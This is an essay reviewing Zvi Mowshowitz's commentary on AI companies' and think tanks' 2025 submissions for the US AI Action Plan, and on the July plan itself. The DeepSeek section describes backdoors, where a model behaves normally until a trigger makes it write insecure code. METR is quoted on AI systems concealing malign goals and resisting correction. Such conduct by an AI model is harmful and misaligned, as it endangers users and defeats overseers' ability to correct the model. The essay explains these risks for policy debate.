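# Zvi Mowshowitz on the US AI Action Plan, from the March 2025 comments to the July 2025 release

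## The White House request for comments and Anthropic's submission, March 2025

Zvi Mowshowitz is an American writer whose newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, covers developments in artificial intelligence. In 2025 he reviewed the advice that AI companies and think tanks gave the White House on a national AI plan, and then the plan itself, America's AI Action Plan, which the administration published on July 23. Mowshowitz has a mathematics degree, played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and worked at the trading firm Jane Street. He says the newsletter is free to read and usually has five posts a week, including a long AI update that covers topics from everyday uses of language models to the chance of catastrophe. He also warns readers that he writes fast and cannot check every fact, and he got one detail wrong in his Anthropic review.

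President Trump called for the plan in executive order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which he signed on January 23. The order made "global AI dominance" the policy of the United States and gave the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan. They also had to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, so that any actions that conflicted with the new policy could be undone.

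The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) then asked the public what the plan should contain. The Federal Register's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) allowed anyone to send one reply of up to 15 pages by March 15, on any topic from chips to export controls. OSTP promised only to consider the replies, and kept the right to reuse them without attribution. Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025) reported an early count six days after the deadline. In April the White House (2025) announced more than 10,000. NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to* the request, has 10,068 with duplicates removed, so the early count was evidently incomplete.

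Mowshowitz judges documents like these by whether the writers take existential risk seriously, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, and whether the proposals would be better than doing nothing. The second standard is much lower, but he thinks many AI policy proposals still fail to meet it. Anthropic's submission easily met the second standard but did badly on the first.

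### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is one of the companies developing frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. Semafor's *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* described it as one of the first technology companies to publish a reply. In its ten-page submission to OSTP, dated March 6, Anthropic (2025) assumed that "powerful AI" would arrive while Trump was in office.

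Anthropic defined powerful AI as systems that would match or beat Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use any interface available to a person at a computer, work independently on tasks lasting hours or weeks, and run laboratory and factory equipment through digital connections. This is a higher bar than the usual definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In the submission, Anthropic expected such systems to emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", while its shorter public summary narrowed this to late 2026 or early 2027.

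The first of Anthropic's six requests was that the government be able to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for national security risks. This required keeping the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department office that tested models under voluntary agreements with their developers. (The administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in mid-2025.) It also required standard tests, classified computers to run them on, and federal staff who could interpret the results. Anthropic cited its own findings as a reason to act quickly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, had shown "concerning improvements" in its capacity to support parts of biological weapons development. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model free for anyone to download, had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons even when the questioner clearly meant harm.

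The second request concerned export controls, the US rules on which advanced chips and chipmaking tools companies may sell to which countries. Anthropic wanted the rules to cover the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for sale to China. It wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign agreements with Washington before hosting data centers of more than 50,000 American chips. It wanted more money for enforcement and a lower limit on orders that could go through without review. And it wanted export restrictions on "certain model weights", the trained numbers that make up a model. (In June 2026, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the same administration put Anthropic's own Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls.)

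To improve security at AI companies, Anthropic proposed channels for sharing threat information with intelligence agencies, faster security clearances, new federal standards for protecting the computer clusters that train and run models, and incentives in government contracts. It also asked for 50 additional gigawatts of power dedicated to AI by 2027, because it projected that training a single frontier model would draw about five gigawatts by then. Agustín Covarrubias, in *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), wrote that 50 gigawatts is about 4% of US grid capacity.

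In the second-to-last request, Anthropic asked the government to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI to each one. The last request was for better economic data, with Census Bureau survey questions about AI use and a study of how AI might change the tax base.

### The "least you can do" agenda

Mowshowitz, in *AI #107*, headed his review "Anthropic Anemically Advises America's AI Action Plan". He called the requests a "least you can do" agenda because he considered nearly every item a free action, a term from games for a move that uses up nothing. The government would do the testing and hiring, share intelligence, issue permits and buy software, while companies would only benefit. On model testing, he noted that Anthropic asked for no requirements on private entities, not even that developers tell the government when they train a frontier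 model. He made an exception for export controls, since tighter rules would cost American companies real sales.

Mowshowitz's review is right about the list of recommendations but a little unfair to the rest of the document. Before the list, Anthropic wrote that if there is evidence of critical national security risks, "then developers like Anthropic should be required" to test for them. The review leaves that sentence out, but the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, cited it in its newsletter, *AI Action Plan Responses*. Mowshowitz also wrote that Anthropic had not suggested spending money outside export controls, although it had asked for "substantial AI acquisitions" in the president's budget, a kind of spending that is easy for an AI company to recommend.

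The missing sentence does not change much. Anthropic put the requirement off until the government could gather and weigh the evidence, and did not say how much evidence would be enough. In the same section, it reported that its newest model was getting better at biological weapons tasks. Someone who wanted mandatory testing could have used that finding to argue for it.

Mowshowitz's larger complaint was that Anthropic's requests were too modest for its forecast. Anthropic expected what it called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within about two years, and wrote that the government should prepare "ambitious policy responses". If the world is about to change that much, he asked, should the government take only the steps that have no downside? He found no trade-offs outside export controls, and nothing that would upset anyone. "The tragedy," he wrote, "is that even the most aware actors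 don't dare suggest" what the situation will require.

A week later, at the start of *OpenAI #11*, Mowshowitz added that he had especially disliked how aggressively Anthropic sidelined existential risk. Anthropic's submission supports his criticism. The dangers it covers are weapons, cyberattacks, smuggled chips and stolen models, which all involve things people do with AI or to it. It comes closest to addressing AI escaping human control when it proposes that the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies study the security needed to keep "sufficient control" over highly agentic models, which act with little supervision. A commenter under Anthropic's crossposted summary on the forum LessWrong also wanted more, objecting to relying on tests after the fact and writing that if this were like making a car, "we should install seatbelts and maybe institute a speed limit."

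Mowshowitz also addressed readers who do not share his fears. He used the production possibilities frontier, a curve economists draw to show the most an economy can make of one good for each amount of another. An economy inside the curve can make more of one good without making less of the other. His two goods were "America wins" and "we do not all lose", and he argued that a policy limited to free actions sits well inside the curve. Even an official who cared only about beating China should therefore want more security and transparency than Anthropic had requested. Security, he wrote, is vital to deploying the technology at all, and transparency is "highly valuable".

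The half about security has good support, some of it from Anthropic. A rival that stole one frontier model would get the product of all the computing power that export controls had denied it. The theft would harm the whole country as well as the company, so a company acting only in its own interest will probably spend too little on preventing it, which gives the government a reason to step in. Testing can also recoup its cost. Elsewhere in *AI #107*, Mowshowitz backed a defense of the AI Safety Institute by Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped write the plan, and added that verifying safety speeds up the adoption of AI because it gives buyers legal and practical assurances. He made a similar point in July in *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, writing that "security is capability", since nobody can deploy what they can't rely on.

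Mowshowitz argues much less for transparency, asserting its value in half a sentence of the March review. A skeptic could fairly reply that publishing test results takes staff time and may give competitors useful information. The argument also has a limit, as Mowshowitz grants in the July post when he says that at some point safety does conflict with rapid progress. It works for precautions that require few resources or whose benefits make up for the resources they use. It gives an official who cares only about the race no reason to hold back a finished model for six months, and Mowshowitz presumably thinks some measures of that kind will be necessary.

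Even so, he supported the recommendations as "good things to do on the margin", and took no position on only two details. One was whether to ban sales of the H20 chip. The other was how large an order could skip review under the Diffusion Rule, a regulation from Biden's last weeks that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips each could buy. Early in the review he gives this threshold as 1,700 H100s, but at the end he mistakenly gives it as 1,700 A100s, which are an older and weaker Nvidia chip. Anthropic's text has H100s and puts the order at about $40 million, or roughly $23,500 a chip, which is consistent with the price of an H100. The error doesn't affect his argument. Anthropic didn't propose a new number either, and suggested leaving the choice to the four members of the government's End-User Review Committee. Mowshowitz thought the government should fund real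 enforcement wherever it sets the threshold.

### Was it right to ask for so little?

Anthropic was writing to an administration that wanted to limit AI regulation. In its request, OSTP said the plan should keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private companies, and that Biden's order had hampered them in this way. In February, Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off, as Stephanie Pell recalls in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025). If a company had answered with a list of new obligations, the administration might well have ignored the rest of its submission. The Center for AI Safety warned its readers to treat the companies' replies as political documents, probably written with their audience in mind.

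Some of the requests were also less modest than they look now. Asking the government to keep the AI Safety Institute may have been the least Anthropic could do, but in March 2025 nobody could be sure the institute would survive. Mowshowitz called it fortunate that the institute had escaped the administration's mass firing of recent hires.

The July plan is a partial test of Anthropic's case. Anthropic welcomed the plan on the day it came out and said that many of the recommendations "reflect" its own March submission. The company pointed to faster permits for data centers and power, the removal of obstacles to federal use of AI, and CAISI's continued testing of frontier models. It also praised the plan's support for research into how AI models work and how to control them, which it had not requested in March. Lawfare reported that the safety provisions pleasantly surprised many people worried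 about AI risk, and that the surprise was warranted given the language of the January order. Mowshowitz also wrote in July that the worried had "severely lowered expectations" about what they could reasonably ask of this administration, conceding a good part of Anthropic's case.

The July statement is weak evidence that modesty worked, though, because Anthropic had every reason to stress the overlap between its requests and the plan. OpenAI and Google had also asked for more energy and more federal adoption of AI, and an administration bent on dominance probably wanted permits and procurement anyway. Nobody outside the government can trace a line of the plan to one company's letter, since OSTP received 10,068 comments and could reuse them without attribution. Anthropic's request on export controls, which would have cost somebody money, did worse. The plan called for stricter enforcement,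 but the administration had just reversed itself and allowed H20 sales to China. Anthropic objected that the chip's memory bandwidth, which governs how fast a model can produce answers, was beyond anything made in China, and that Huawei was struggling to make enough chips of its own.

Anthropic's other regret was about transparency, where it "would have liked to see the report do more". In July it wanted leading developers to be required to report publicly on their safety tests and on what their models can do, ideally under a single national standard. Until the federal government set one, Anthropic would continue to oppose attempts to stop states from passing their own laws. Yet in March it had asked the administration only to find ways to "encourage" companies to share more about how they develop, test and protect their models. The White House might well have refused a firmer request, and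 that might have made it less receptive to Anthropic's other proposals. But Anthropic can't show that the milder request on transparency achieved more than a stronger one would have, because it never made the stronger request in its submission.

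## The submissions of OpenAI, Google and the think tanks, March 2025

OpenAI replied to the White House on March 13, a week after Anthropic. Anthropic had asked for almost no binding rules on AI companies, and OpenAI went further by asking the federal government to stop states from imposing them. Christopher Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, signed the 15-page submission and warned on its first page of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

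Anthropic's submission had disappointed Mowshowitz, but OpenAI's disgusted him. In *OpenAI #11* he called it "disingenuous jingoistic propaganda" and objected in particular to its requests for relief from state AI laws, measures against Chinese AI, and free use of copyrighted work for training. He has a good case about the tone, but he sometimes makes the requests sound more extreme than they were.

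### Relief from state laws

OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states so far that year and asked for "relief" from them through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Under its proposal, companies could join a voluntary partnership overseen by the Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. The government would evaluate models and share classified threat intelligence. Companies that joined would get "liability protections", including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models, and an easier path to federal contracts. OpenAI's example of such a rule was SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow safety plans. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

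Mowshowitz described this as a request for no requirements on AI "whatsoever on any level" and for "exemption from all liability". The liability claim exaggerates. OpenAI asked for protection only for participating companies, and the only protection it named was from state rules on frontier model security. It did not ask for immunity from ordinary lawsuits over defective products or from federal fines for deceiving customers.

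Still, his conclusion is understandable. The word "including" implies other protections, which OpenAI did not list. Joining would also be "purely voluntary and optional", and OpenAI named no duties for members, so every large developer would presumably sign up. Fortune (2025) noted that most of the top AI companies, OpenAI among them, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. OpenAI was now asking for preemption in return.

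The claim that OpenAI wanted no requirements has one clear exception, its proposal to require AI companies to give public universities "meaningful amounts of compute". Later in the same post, Mowshowitz calls the proposal a tax on AI companies and says it makes no economic sense.

He also thought the preemption scheme was legally incoherent, "halfway towards something unbelievably radical" without any attempt to carry it out. He does not mention the footnote where Lehane says that preemption "will require an act of Congress". So OpenAI knew that the White House could not grant its main request alone, but it proposed no legislation. A footnote is also an odd place for a condition on which the whole scheme depends. Fortune got the impression that OpenAI did not want federal legislation.

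### DeepSeek and open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 in January as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Lehane called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and compared it to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips. He warned against building on its models in critical infrastructure because the Chinese government could compel the company to manipulate them. He also wrote that users were giving up their privacy because Chinese law obliges DeepSeek to hand over user data on demand.

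Mowshowitz headed his reply "OpenAI Attempts to Ban DeepSeek". OpenAI wanted governments to coordinate global bans on Chinese AI infrastructure such as Huawei's chips. It made a narrower proposal on models, suggesting that data centers in friendly countries might have to avoid Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". The submission does not call for banning DeepSeek by name, although its description of DeepSeek closely matches those criteria.

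Mowshowitz's technical objection was that OpenAI had misunderstood open models. He argued that nobody in China can alter a copy already running on someone else's computer or take the data its owner enters. Whether he is right depends on how people use the model. OpenAI's warning is accurate for people who use DeepSeek's own app, because their data goes to the company's servers, where the company can change the model at any time. Mowshowitz is right on both points about a hospital that downloads the weights and runs them on its own machines, since DeepSeek cannot later change the hospital's file and patients' records need never leave the building.

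DeepSeek could, however, manipulate a model before releasing it. A developer can train a model to behave normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or date, and then do something harmful, such as writing code with a security hole. Every downloaded copy would contain this backdoor. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank (IFP), wrote in its submission that there is "no reliable way of detecting" backdoors in open models. It added that governments and large organizations rarely revisit their first choice of model because procurement is slow. An organization that stays with DeepSeek will presumably install its next release too. OpenAI gave no evidence that DeepSeek had hidden anything in R1. But Lehane had written about what the company "could be compelled" to do, and that risk remains even though R1's weights are public.

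The "state-controlled" label for DeepSeek also seemed more plausible a week later. In *AI #108*, Mowshowitz passed on reports that the company's employees had been told to hand in their passports, that a provincial government was screening its investors, and that officials had warned recruiters not to approach its staff.

A ban could be a bad idea even if the risk is real. Mowshowitz compared it to the Jones Act, the 1920 law that reserves shipping between American ports for American-built ships. He cited the law as proof that banning the competition can leave an industry unable to compete. Saudi Aramco's chief had just said that DeepSeek made a "big difference" to the oil company's operations. Mowshowitz proposed persuading Aramco to use Claude or ChatGPT instead, or Google's Gemma if it needed an open model. He wanted someone to turn Gemma into a reasoning model.

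### Copyright

Fair use is the American doctrine that lets people use copyrighted work without permission in some circumstances. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the work and whether it damages the market for the original. OpenAI argued that training qualifies because models learn patterns and do not reproduce works for the public. Mowshowitz called that argument "defensible", but he preferred mandatory licensing like that for music on the radio, where a station can play a song without negotiating with its writer and the writer still gets paid.

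OpenAI asked for less on copyright than Mowshowitz's heading, "OpenAI Demands Absolute Fair Use or Else", suggests. It wanted the government to resist foreign copyright rules, keep track of how much data American companies can get, open up more government data, and weigh in on court cases where necessary. The "or else" is fair, though, since Lehane wrote that if Chinese developers had unrestricted data and American companies lost fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over."

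Mowshowitz called this "patently absurd" because "everything is power laws". Models improve more and more slowly as developers add data, so losing some of it should make a model only somewhat worse. OpenAI had made a similar point eight pages earlier, writing that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources behind it. Each doubling of resources therefore adds the same amount of intelligence, and a company that lost half its resources would lose the gain from one doubling. That would hurt the company in a close race, but it would not end the race. Lehane also wrote that government data would be "particularly important" if copyright rules restricted companies' access to training data, advice that would be useful only if the race were still going.

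Mowshowitz's argument also has a weakness. He imagined the labs losing "some percentage" of their data, but copyright automatically covers nearly everything people write today, including most web pages. Without fair use, the labs might lose most of their text unless they could license it. Mowshowitz doubted they would obey such a rule anyway. Later in March he wrote about Meta's use of pirated books to train its Llama models, and assumed nobody would do anything about it.

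Alexander Doria, who develops models trained only on open data, challenged the legal claim itself. Courts had allowed Google to scan books for its search engine partly because searching a book does not replace buying it. Doria argued that OpenAI's newest products compete directly with writers, journalists and Wikipedia's editors. OpenAI had simply asserted that training does not erode the commercial value of existing works. Some independent experts still sided with OpenAI. Sag (2025), a law professor at Emory University, argued in the submission *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* that a ruling against fair use would contradict precedent and that the government must be ready to act if one came.

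Hollywood replied to OpenAI and Google with an open letter whose signers included Paul McCartney, Cate Blanchett and Ron Howard. They accused the two companies of seeking "a special government exemption" to exploit creative work despite their large revenues. Mowshowitz was not surprised, and thought the letter "unexpectedly polite" since neither company had offered any clear compensation. The companies would need an exemption only if current law forbids this kind of training, which is disputed.

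Trump sided with the companies when he presented the plan on July 23. He said that nobody could run a successful AI program while paying for every article and book, and that China was not doing so. The plan itself made no recommendation on copyright. Mandatory licensing would partly answer Trump's objection, since companies would pay a set fee instead of negotiating with each author. But Mowshowitz did not explain how to divide the money, and nobody can measure what one novel contributed to a model as simply as a radio station can count how often it plays a song.

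### The rest of OpenAI's list, and a defense

Mowshowitz liked several of OpenAI's other ideas. He was "all for" a "National Transmission Highway Act" to speed up power lines, which can take ten years or more to complete, if it dealt only with approvals. He supported special zones with faster permits but considered the tax incentives a handout, except for chip factories, because companies would build anyway once the government let them. He called digitizing the government's paper records "a great idea", but pointed out that it would give American companies no advantage if China could read the same files. He had no faith in OpenAI's plans for worker training.

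His larger complaint was about the difference between OpenAI's researchers and its lobbyists. He praised the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and its recent paper on the dangers of training a model to hide its reasoning. He thought its lobbying was "vice signaling", a deliberate display of bad character to impress people who admire it. The journalist Shakeel Hashim could not see how OpenAI's advice to the White House was compatible with its recent statement that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. A pseudonymous OpenAI employee, roon, answered that the document does mention chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The only mention is in a bullet point about tools and intelligence that the government should give to companies.

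Brakel (2025) said in an April talk, *The White House AI Action Plan*, that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft also lobbied in ways at odds with their public statements on safety. Brakel is policy director at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

Mowshowitz thought the best defense of OpenAI came from John Pressman, who writes about AI online. Pressman argued that the administration had asked how America could get ahead in AI and stay there, so it was reasonable for OpenAI to answer in the administration's own language. He also disliked the framing, but he thought the advice to tighten export controls on China, treat allies better and build more data centers was broadly correct. He had expected to give the document zero or one out of five and gave it about three. He also noticed that Lehane had left out what to do about superintelligent systems that go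 rogue.

Mowshowitz agreed about the omission but rejected the excuse. He replied that vice signaling still counts when the audience demands it, and that even if some of it was unavoidable, OpenAI had done far more than it needed to. Google's submission supports him on the last point. Google answered the same question on the same day and asked for much the same things, without claiming that America would lose the race if it didn't get them.

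### Google

Mowshowitz covered the other submissions in a follow-up post a week later. He described Google's 12-page reply to OSTP (2025) as mostly "Ordinary Decent Corporate Lobbying". He agreed with Google on power lines and permits, on most of its plans for government use of AI, and on making it easier to challenge bad patents. Google cited a study that put the patent office's error rate for software at nearly 40%. He was also willing to listen to Google on export controls. Google wanted lighter burdens on cloud companies and better enforcement, with details to follow in May.

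Mowshowitz called Google's request to preempt state laws on frontier models "a request for a total free pass". Google paired the request with a national framework "focused on protecting national security", and it wanted the government to be able to evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities, but the tests it proposed were voluntary. It also opposed broad disclosure rules and wrote that governments should generally not impose "regulatory checkpoints" on the development of models. If the government adopted all of these proposals, companies would have few binding duties before releasing a model, so "free pass" is a harsh but not unreasonable summary.

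Google was also blunter than OpenAI about liability, writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Mowshowitz was happy to let users harm themselves but thought this went well beyond that. Google argued that whoever controls a step should be responsible for it, and that developers often cannot see what their customers do. That reasoning is sensible when a lawyer files a brief full of invented cases. It works less well when a model helps someone make a pathogen, because the developer decides what the model can do and how well its safeguards work, and the victims cannot expect much compensation from the attacker.

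Mowshowitz was surprised that Google wanted separate AI rules for each use, with stricter ones for emergency rooms than for autocorrect. He called this a "regulatory nightmare" that burdens harmless products and misses the real danger. Separate rules for hospitals and banks make sense if the danger comes from how people use AI, but Mowshowitz locates it in what a model can do, which means a model can be dangerous before any hospital buys it.

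Mowshowitz thought Google's wording on copyright left room for compensation, but he misquoted it slightly. He has Google promising access to data "without impacting rights holders", but Google wrote "without *significantly* impacting rightsholders", admitting that they might lose something. Google also wanted to avoid lengthy negotiations with data owners, which is easier to reconcile with his mandatory license than with ordinary deals. Overall he was "modestly disappointed", mainly because Google had ignored existential risk.

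### The Institute for Progress and MIRI

Mowshowitz praised IFP's requests more than those of any other submission in the follow-up. IFP wanted "Special Compute Zones" where companies could quickly build data centers of at least five gigawatts. In return, the government would require security strong enough to resist foreign intelligence agencies. Mowshowitz had not found this kind of trade in Anthropic's list. IFP argued that the government has to set the requirement because a company that pays for such security when its rivals don't will fall behind them.

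Mowshowitz most welcomed IFP's ambitious research projects, which included work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, on the scale of the Human Genome Project. IFP also proposed tamper-resistant chips, software mathematically proved to be free of bugs, and a highly secure pilot data center. Mowshowitz added that AI companies underinvest in such research even from a selfish point of view. He was more doubtful about prizes and free hosting for American open models, since open models are available to everyone and it is hard to see how anyone could keep a lead in them, as IFP admitted.

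IFP gave a good reason to care about the license threshold for chip exports, on which Mowshowitz had taken no position in his Anthropic review. Each foreign company could order up to 1,700 advanced chips without a license, so a smuggler with 60 shell companies could collect about 100,000, enough for one of the largest data centers then under construction. IFP wanted a much lower limit in countries suspected of smuggling, with exceptions for chips that can report their location. Like Anthropic, it also wanted to restrict the H20. Mowshowitz thought the exceptions sounded "great" if done well, and this time he had no problem with controlling chips like the H20.

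Mowshowitz criticized one of IFP's arguments on tactical grounds. IFP warned that without direction from the White House, the AI Safety Institute might drift into writing general guidelines. He feared the warning would help people who wanted to close the institute because they misunderstood its work. He was also deeply disappointed that IFP, in his view, completely failed to consider existential or catastrophic risks other than authoritarianism. This is unfair on catastrophic risks, because IFP named cyber, biological and chemical weapons and wrote that some models must be kept from adversaries. He is right that it did not discuss AI escaping human control. He suspected that IFP was trying to "sneak" in proposals that would reduce existential risk by defending them on other grounds. He admitted to doing some of this himself, but thought IFP had taken it too far.

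The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligent AI for two decades, openly based its proposals on the view that AI poses existential risks to humanity. Its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* recommended building up the government's expertise, keeping America's technological lead, coordinating with China on AI governance and restricting the spread of dangerous AI. MIRI said these steps would be worthwhile whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz had promised in *AI #108* to look at MIRI's proposals, but in the follow-up he wrote only that Anthropic had been "strategically biting their tongue" and that MIRI was "politely not doing that".

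Two months later, MIRI researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) were less diplomatic. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, they wrote that the default path has "a high likelihood of catastrophe", and they favored preparing to halt frontier AI development.

### How openly they discussed existential risk

OpenAI, Google and IFP all mentioned weapons that people might build with AI. Unlike OpenAI, Google and IFP also wanted the government to develop its own ability to evaluate dangerous models. None of the three discussed a model that acts against its makers, even though OpenAI and Google both wrote that AGI was getting closer. Anthropic came closest among the companies, briefly mentioning a concern about control over highly agentic models.

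Mowshowitz accepted that everyone had to choose between saying what was needed and saying what the administration would listen to. Some groups did both. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, began its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) by warning that these systems may plausibly develop malign goals, conceal them and resist correction. It then asked for better security at AI companies and formal standards for testing, which Anthropic had also requested without giving that reason.

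The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposed a moratorium on systems that could escape human control and a mandatory off-switch for all advanced AI. The institute was writing for President Trump and put both proposals under the heading of protecting the presidency from "power loss to an out-of-control AI".

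## The July 2025 plan and the dispute over its rhetoric

The White House responded to these submissions on July 23, 2025, with *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The 23-page plan has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. These contain 30 short chapters on subjects from open-weight models to the electric grid. Each chapter explains a problem in a paragraph or two and then lists recommended actions, usually naming the agency that should lead them.

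The plan has no legal force. Science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI adviser David Sacks and acting national security adviser Marco Rubio signed it and called its contents "policy recommendations". An agency needs separate authority and funding to carry one out. Trump supplied some of the authority at the launch with three executive orders. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, lists their subjects as data center permits, exports of American AI and "woke AI" in government. How agencies carry out the rest depends largely on how they interpret verbs like "explore", "consider" and "convene".

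In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz tried to ignore what he called the potshots and reviewed the proposed actions one by one. He had been very worried that the plan would do more harm than good, but he found it "net helpful", with many good ideas he had not expected. He also found it insufficient, and wrote that being net helpful did not mean it put us on a path to survive. His usual complaint was that a chapter's proposals were too weak or left something out. Only two passages seriously worried him for what they contained, one on ideological bias in AI and one on state laws.

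### What he praised

The White House admits in the plan that experts often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It recommends a research program, led by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, to make AI systems easier to interpret, easier to control and harder to trick. Mowshowitz was "pleasantly surprised to see this here at all" and said he would leave it at that, perhaps to avoid drawing attention to it. The plan justifies the research on the grounds that the military cannot rely on systems it cannot predict. Mowshowitz agreed that the work was vital to winning the race, even for people who do not share his view that the AIs themselves are the most likely winners.

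He was just as pleased that the White House wanted CAISI to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, namely cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and new security vulnerabilities. He thought this list left out the most important dangers, but wrote that "what matters is what we do." Most of his review relies on the reasoning that a government that hires good evaluators to look for bioweapons risks will have evaluators when it starts to worry about something else.

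Specialists liked the same provisions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* called it critical that the plan included the testing. The Institute for Law & AI also highlighted the testing, as well as the interpretability research and CAISI's work on standards.

Mowshowitz considered biology the biggest practical danger in the near term. Laboratories can order DNA by sending a sequence to a company that makes it, and someone could use such orders to build a pathogen. Companies can screen for this by comparing each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and by checking who the customer is. The White House wanted to require every research institution with federal funding to use only suppliers that screen, and to enforce the rule "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It also wanted suppliers to share data, so that a suspicious customer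 could not go to another company.

This is one of the firmest provisions in the plan. It would affect more than grant holders, because suppliers that wanted to sell to universities would have to set up screening. But a supplier without such customers could ignore the rule, and a terrorist would presumably look for that kind of supplier. Mowshowitz thought the steps were very helpful, but his answer to whether they were sufficient was "Oh, hell no."

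Incident response means preparing for AI systems that fail or come under attack. The White House wanted to add AI to the government's existing playbooks for cyber incidents, and to have CAISI work with industry on standards and equipment for response teams. Mowshowitz called these good first steps but wanted officials to prepare for a much wider range of serious accidents. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the AI policy think tank IAPS, was excited to see the proposals carried out.

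Mowshowitz quoted one defense proposal in full because he thought the government needed more like it. Under it, the Pentagon would sign agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. He liked that someone was thinking ahead. His condition for military use of AI in general was that the Pentagon use only models it could trust, which for him ruled out Chinese models and Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

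He was positive but less excited about much of the rest. He approved of automated laboratories, better scientific datasets and a possible program to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands. He liked apprenticeships and doubted that retraining programs would do much, but thought they were cheap enough to try. He supported lighter environmental review for data centers and the use of federal land for them. He thought the chapter on the grid had a lot of "connect what we have" and not much "build more", which is a fair description, since its main advice is to keep old power plants open, get more out of existing lines and connect new sources quickly.

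### What he found missing

The plan does not mention AGI, superintelligence or the possibility of losing control of AI, under those or any other names. Congressional Democrats attacked the plan in a statement that mentioned AGI once. Mowshowitz remarked that this was one more mention than the plan contained. The law firm Goodwin (2025) noticed that the word "safety" appears only once in the plan. It is in the phrase "safety-critical", in a passage about cybersecurity.

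Mowshowitz overstates the omission at one point, when he writes that, according to the plan's opening, there are no potential downsides to consider. On the next page, the AI Action Plan promises to stop criminals and rivals from misusing or stealing AI, and to "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks". An official worried about losing control of AI could cite that last phrase, though it gives no hint of that worry.

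He also thought the AI Action Plan was an attempt to prepare the country for AGI as well as possible without saying so. He may be right, since Dean Ball, one of the people behind the plan, has written seriously about where AI is heading. But the text isn't enough to confirm this, because an official who only wanted dependable weapons could have written the same chapter on interpretability.

The other omissions Mowshowitz identified concern things the administration was doing elsewhere. It wanted far more electricity but was hostile to solar and wind power. The plan favors "dispatchable" sources, which operators can turn up when needed, and names geothermal energy, nuclear fission and fusion as promising technologies. This makes some sense because data centers run all night. Mowshowitz replied that the country would depend on solar for a while whatever happened, and he favored adding batteries.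 He doubted that new reactors would arrive in time, since regulators had 18 months just to revise their rules.

The White House also wanted skilled workers while making skilled immigration harder, and scientific breakthroughs while cutting research funding. Mowshowitz accepted that the AI Action Plan could not change these policies. The plan is not to blame for them, but a plan for winning a race is worth less if the same government is cutting its own supply of electricity and scientists.

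His last complaint was that many proposals were too weak. The plan promises frameworks, standards and guidance for defending AI systems against attack, and he asked whether the people who most needed to follow them would. He thought a new standard was not much of a response if AGI might arrive by 2028. Harlan Stewart of MIRI similarly criticized the plan's lack of urgency. Mowshowitz thought this was fair, since reality "does not grade on a curve", but he added that people can only do their best in their circumstances.

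### Testing before release

Mowshowitz asked how the government would make sure CAISI tested models before their release, and what it would do if CAISI found something.

The first question was partly answered by mid-2026. In May, CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the plan. On June 2, Trump signed executive order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), giving agencies 60 days to design a framework for early access. Developers could give the government a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developers and the government would choose together.

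The order is narrower than Mowshowitz's question. It covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, as measured by a classified test, and the director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking. The plan had put CAISI in charge of testing for both dangers, but under the order, the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the offices to consult. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing.

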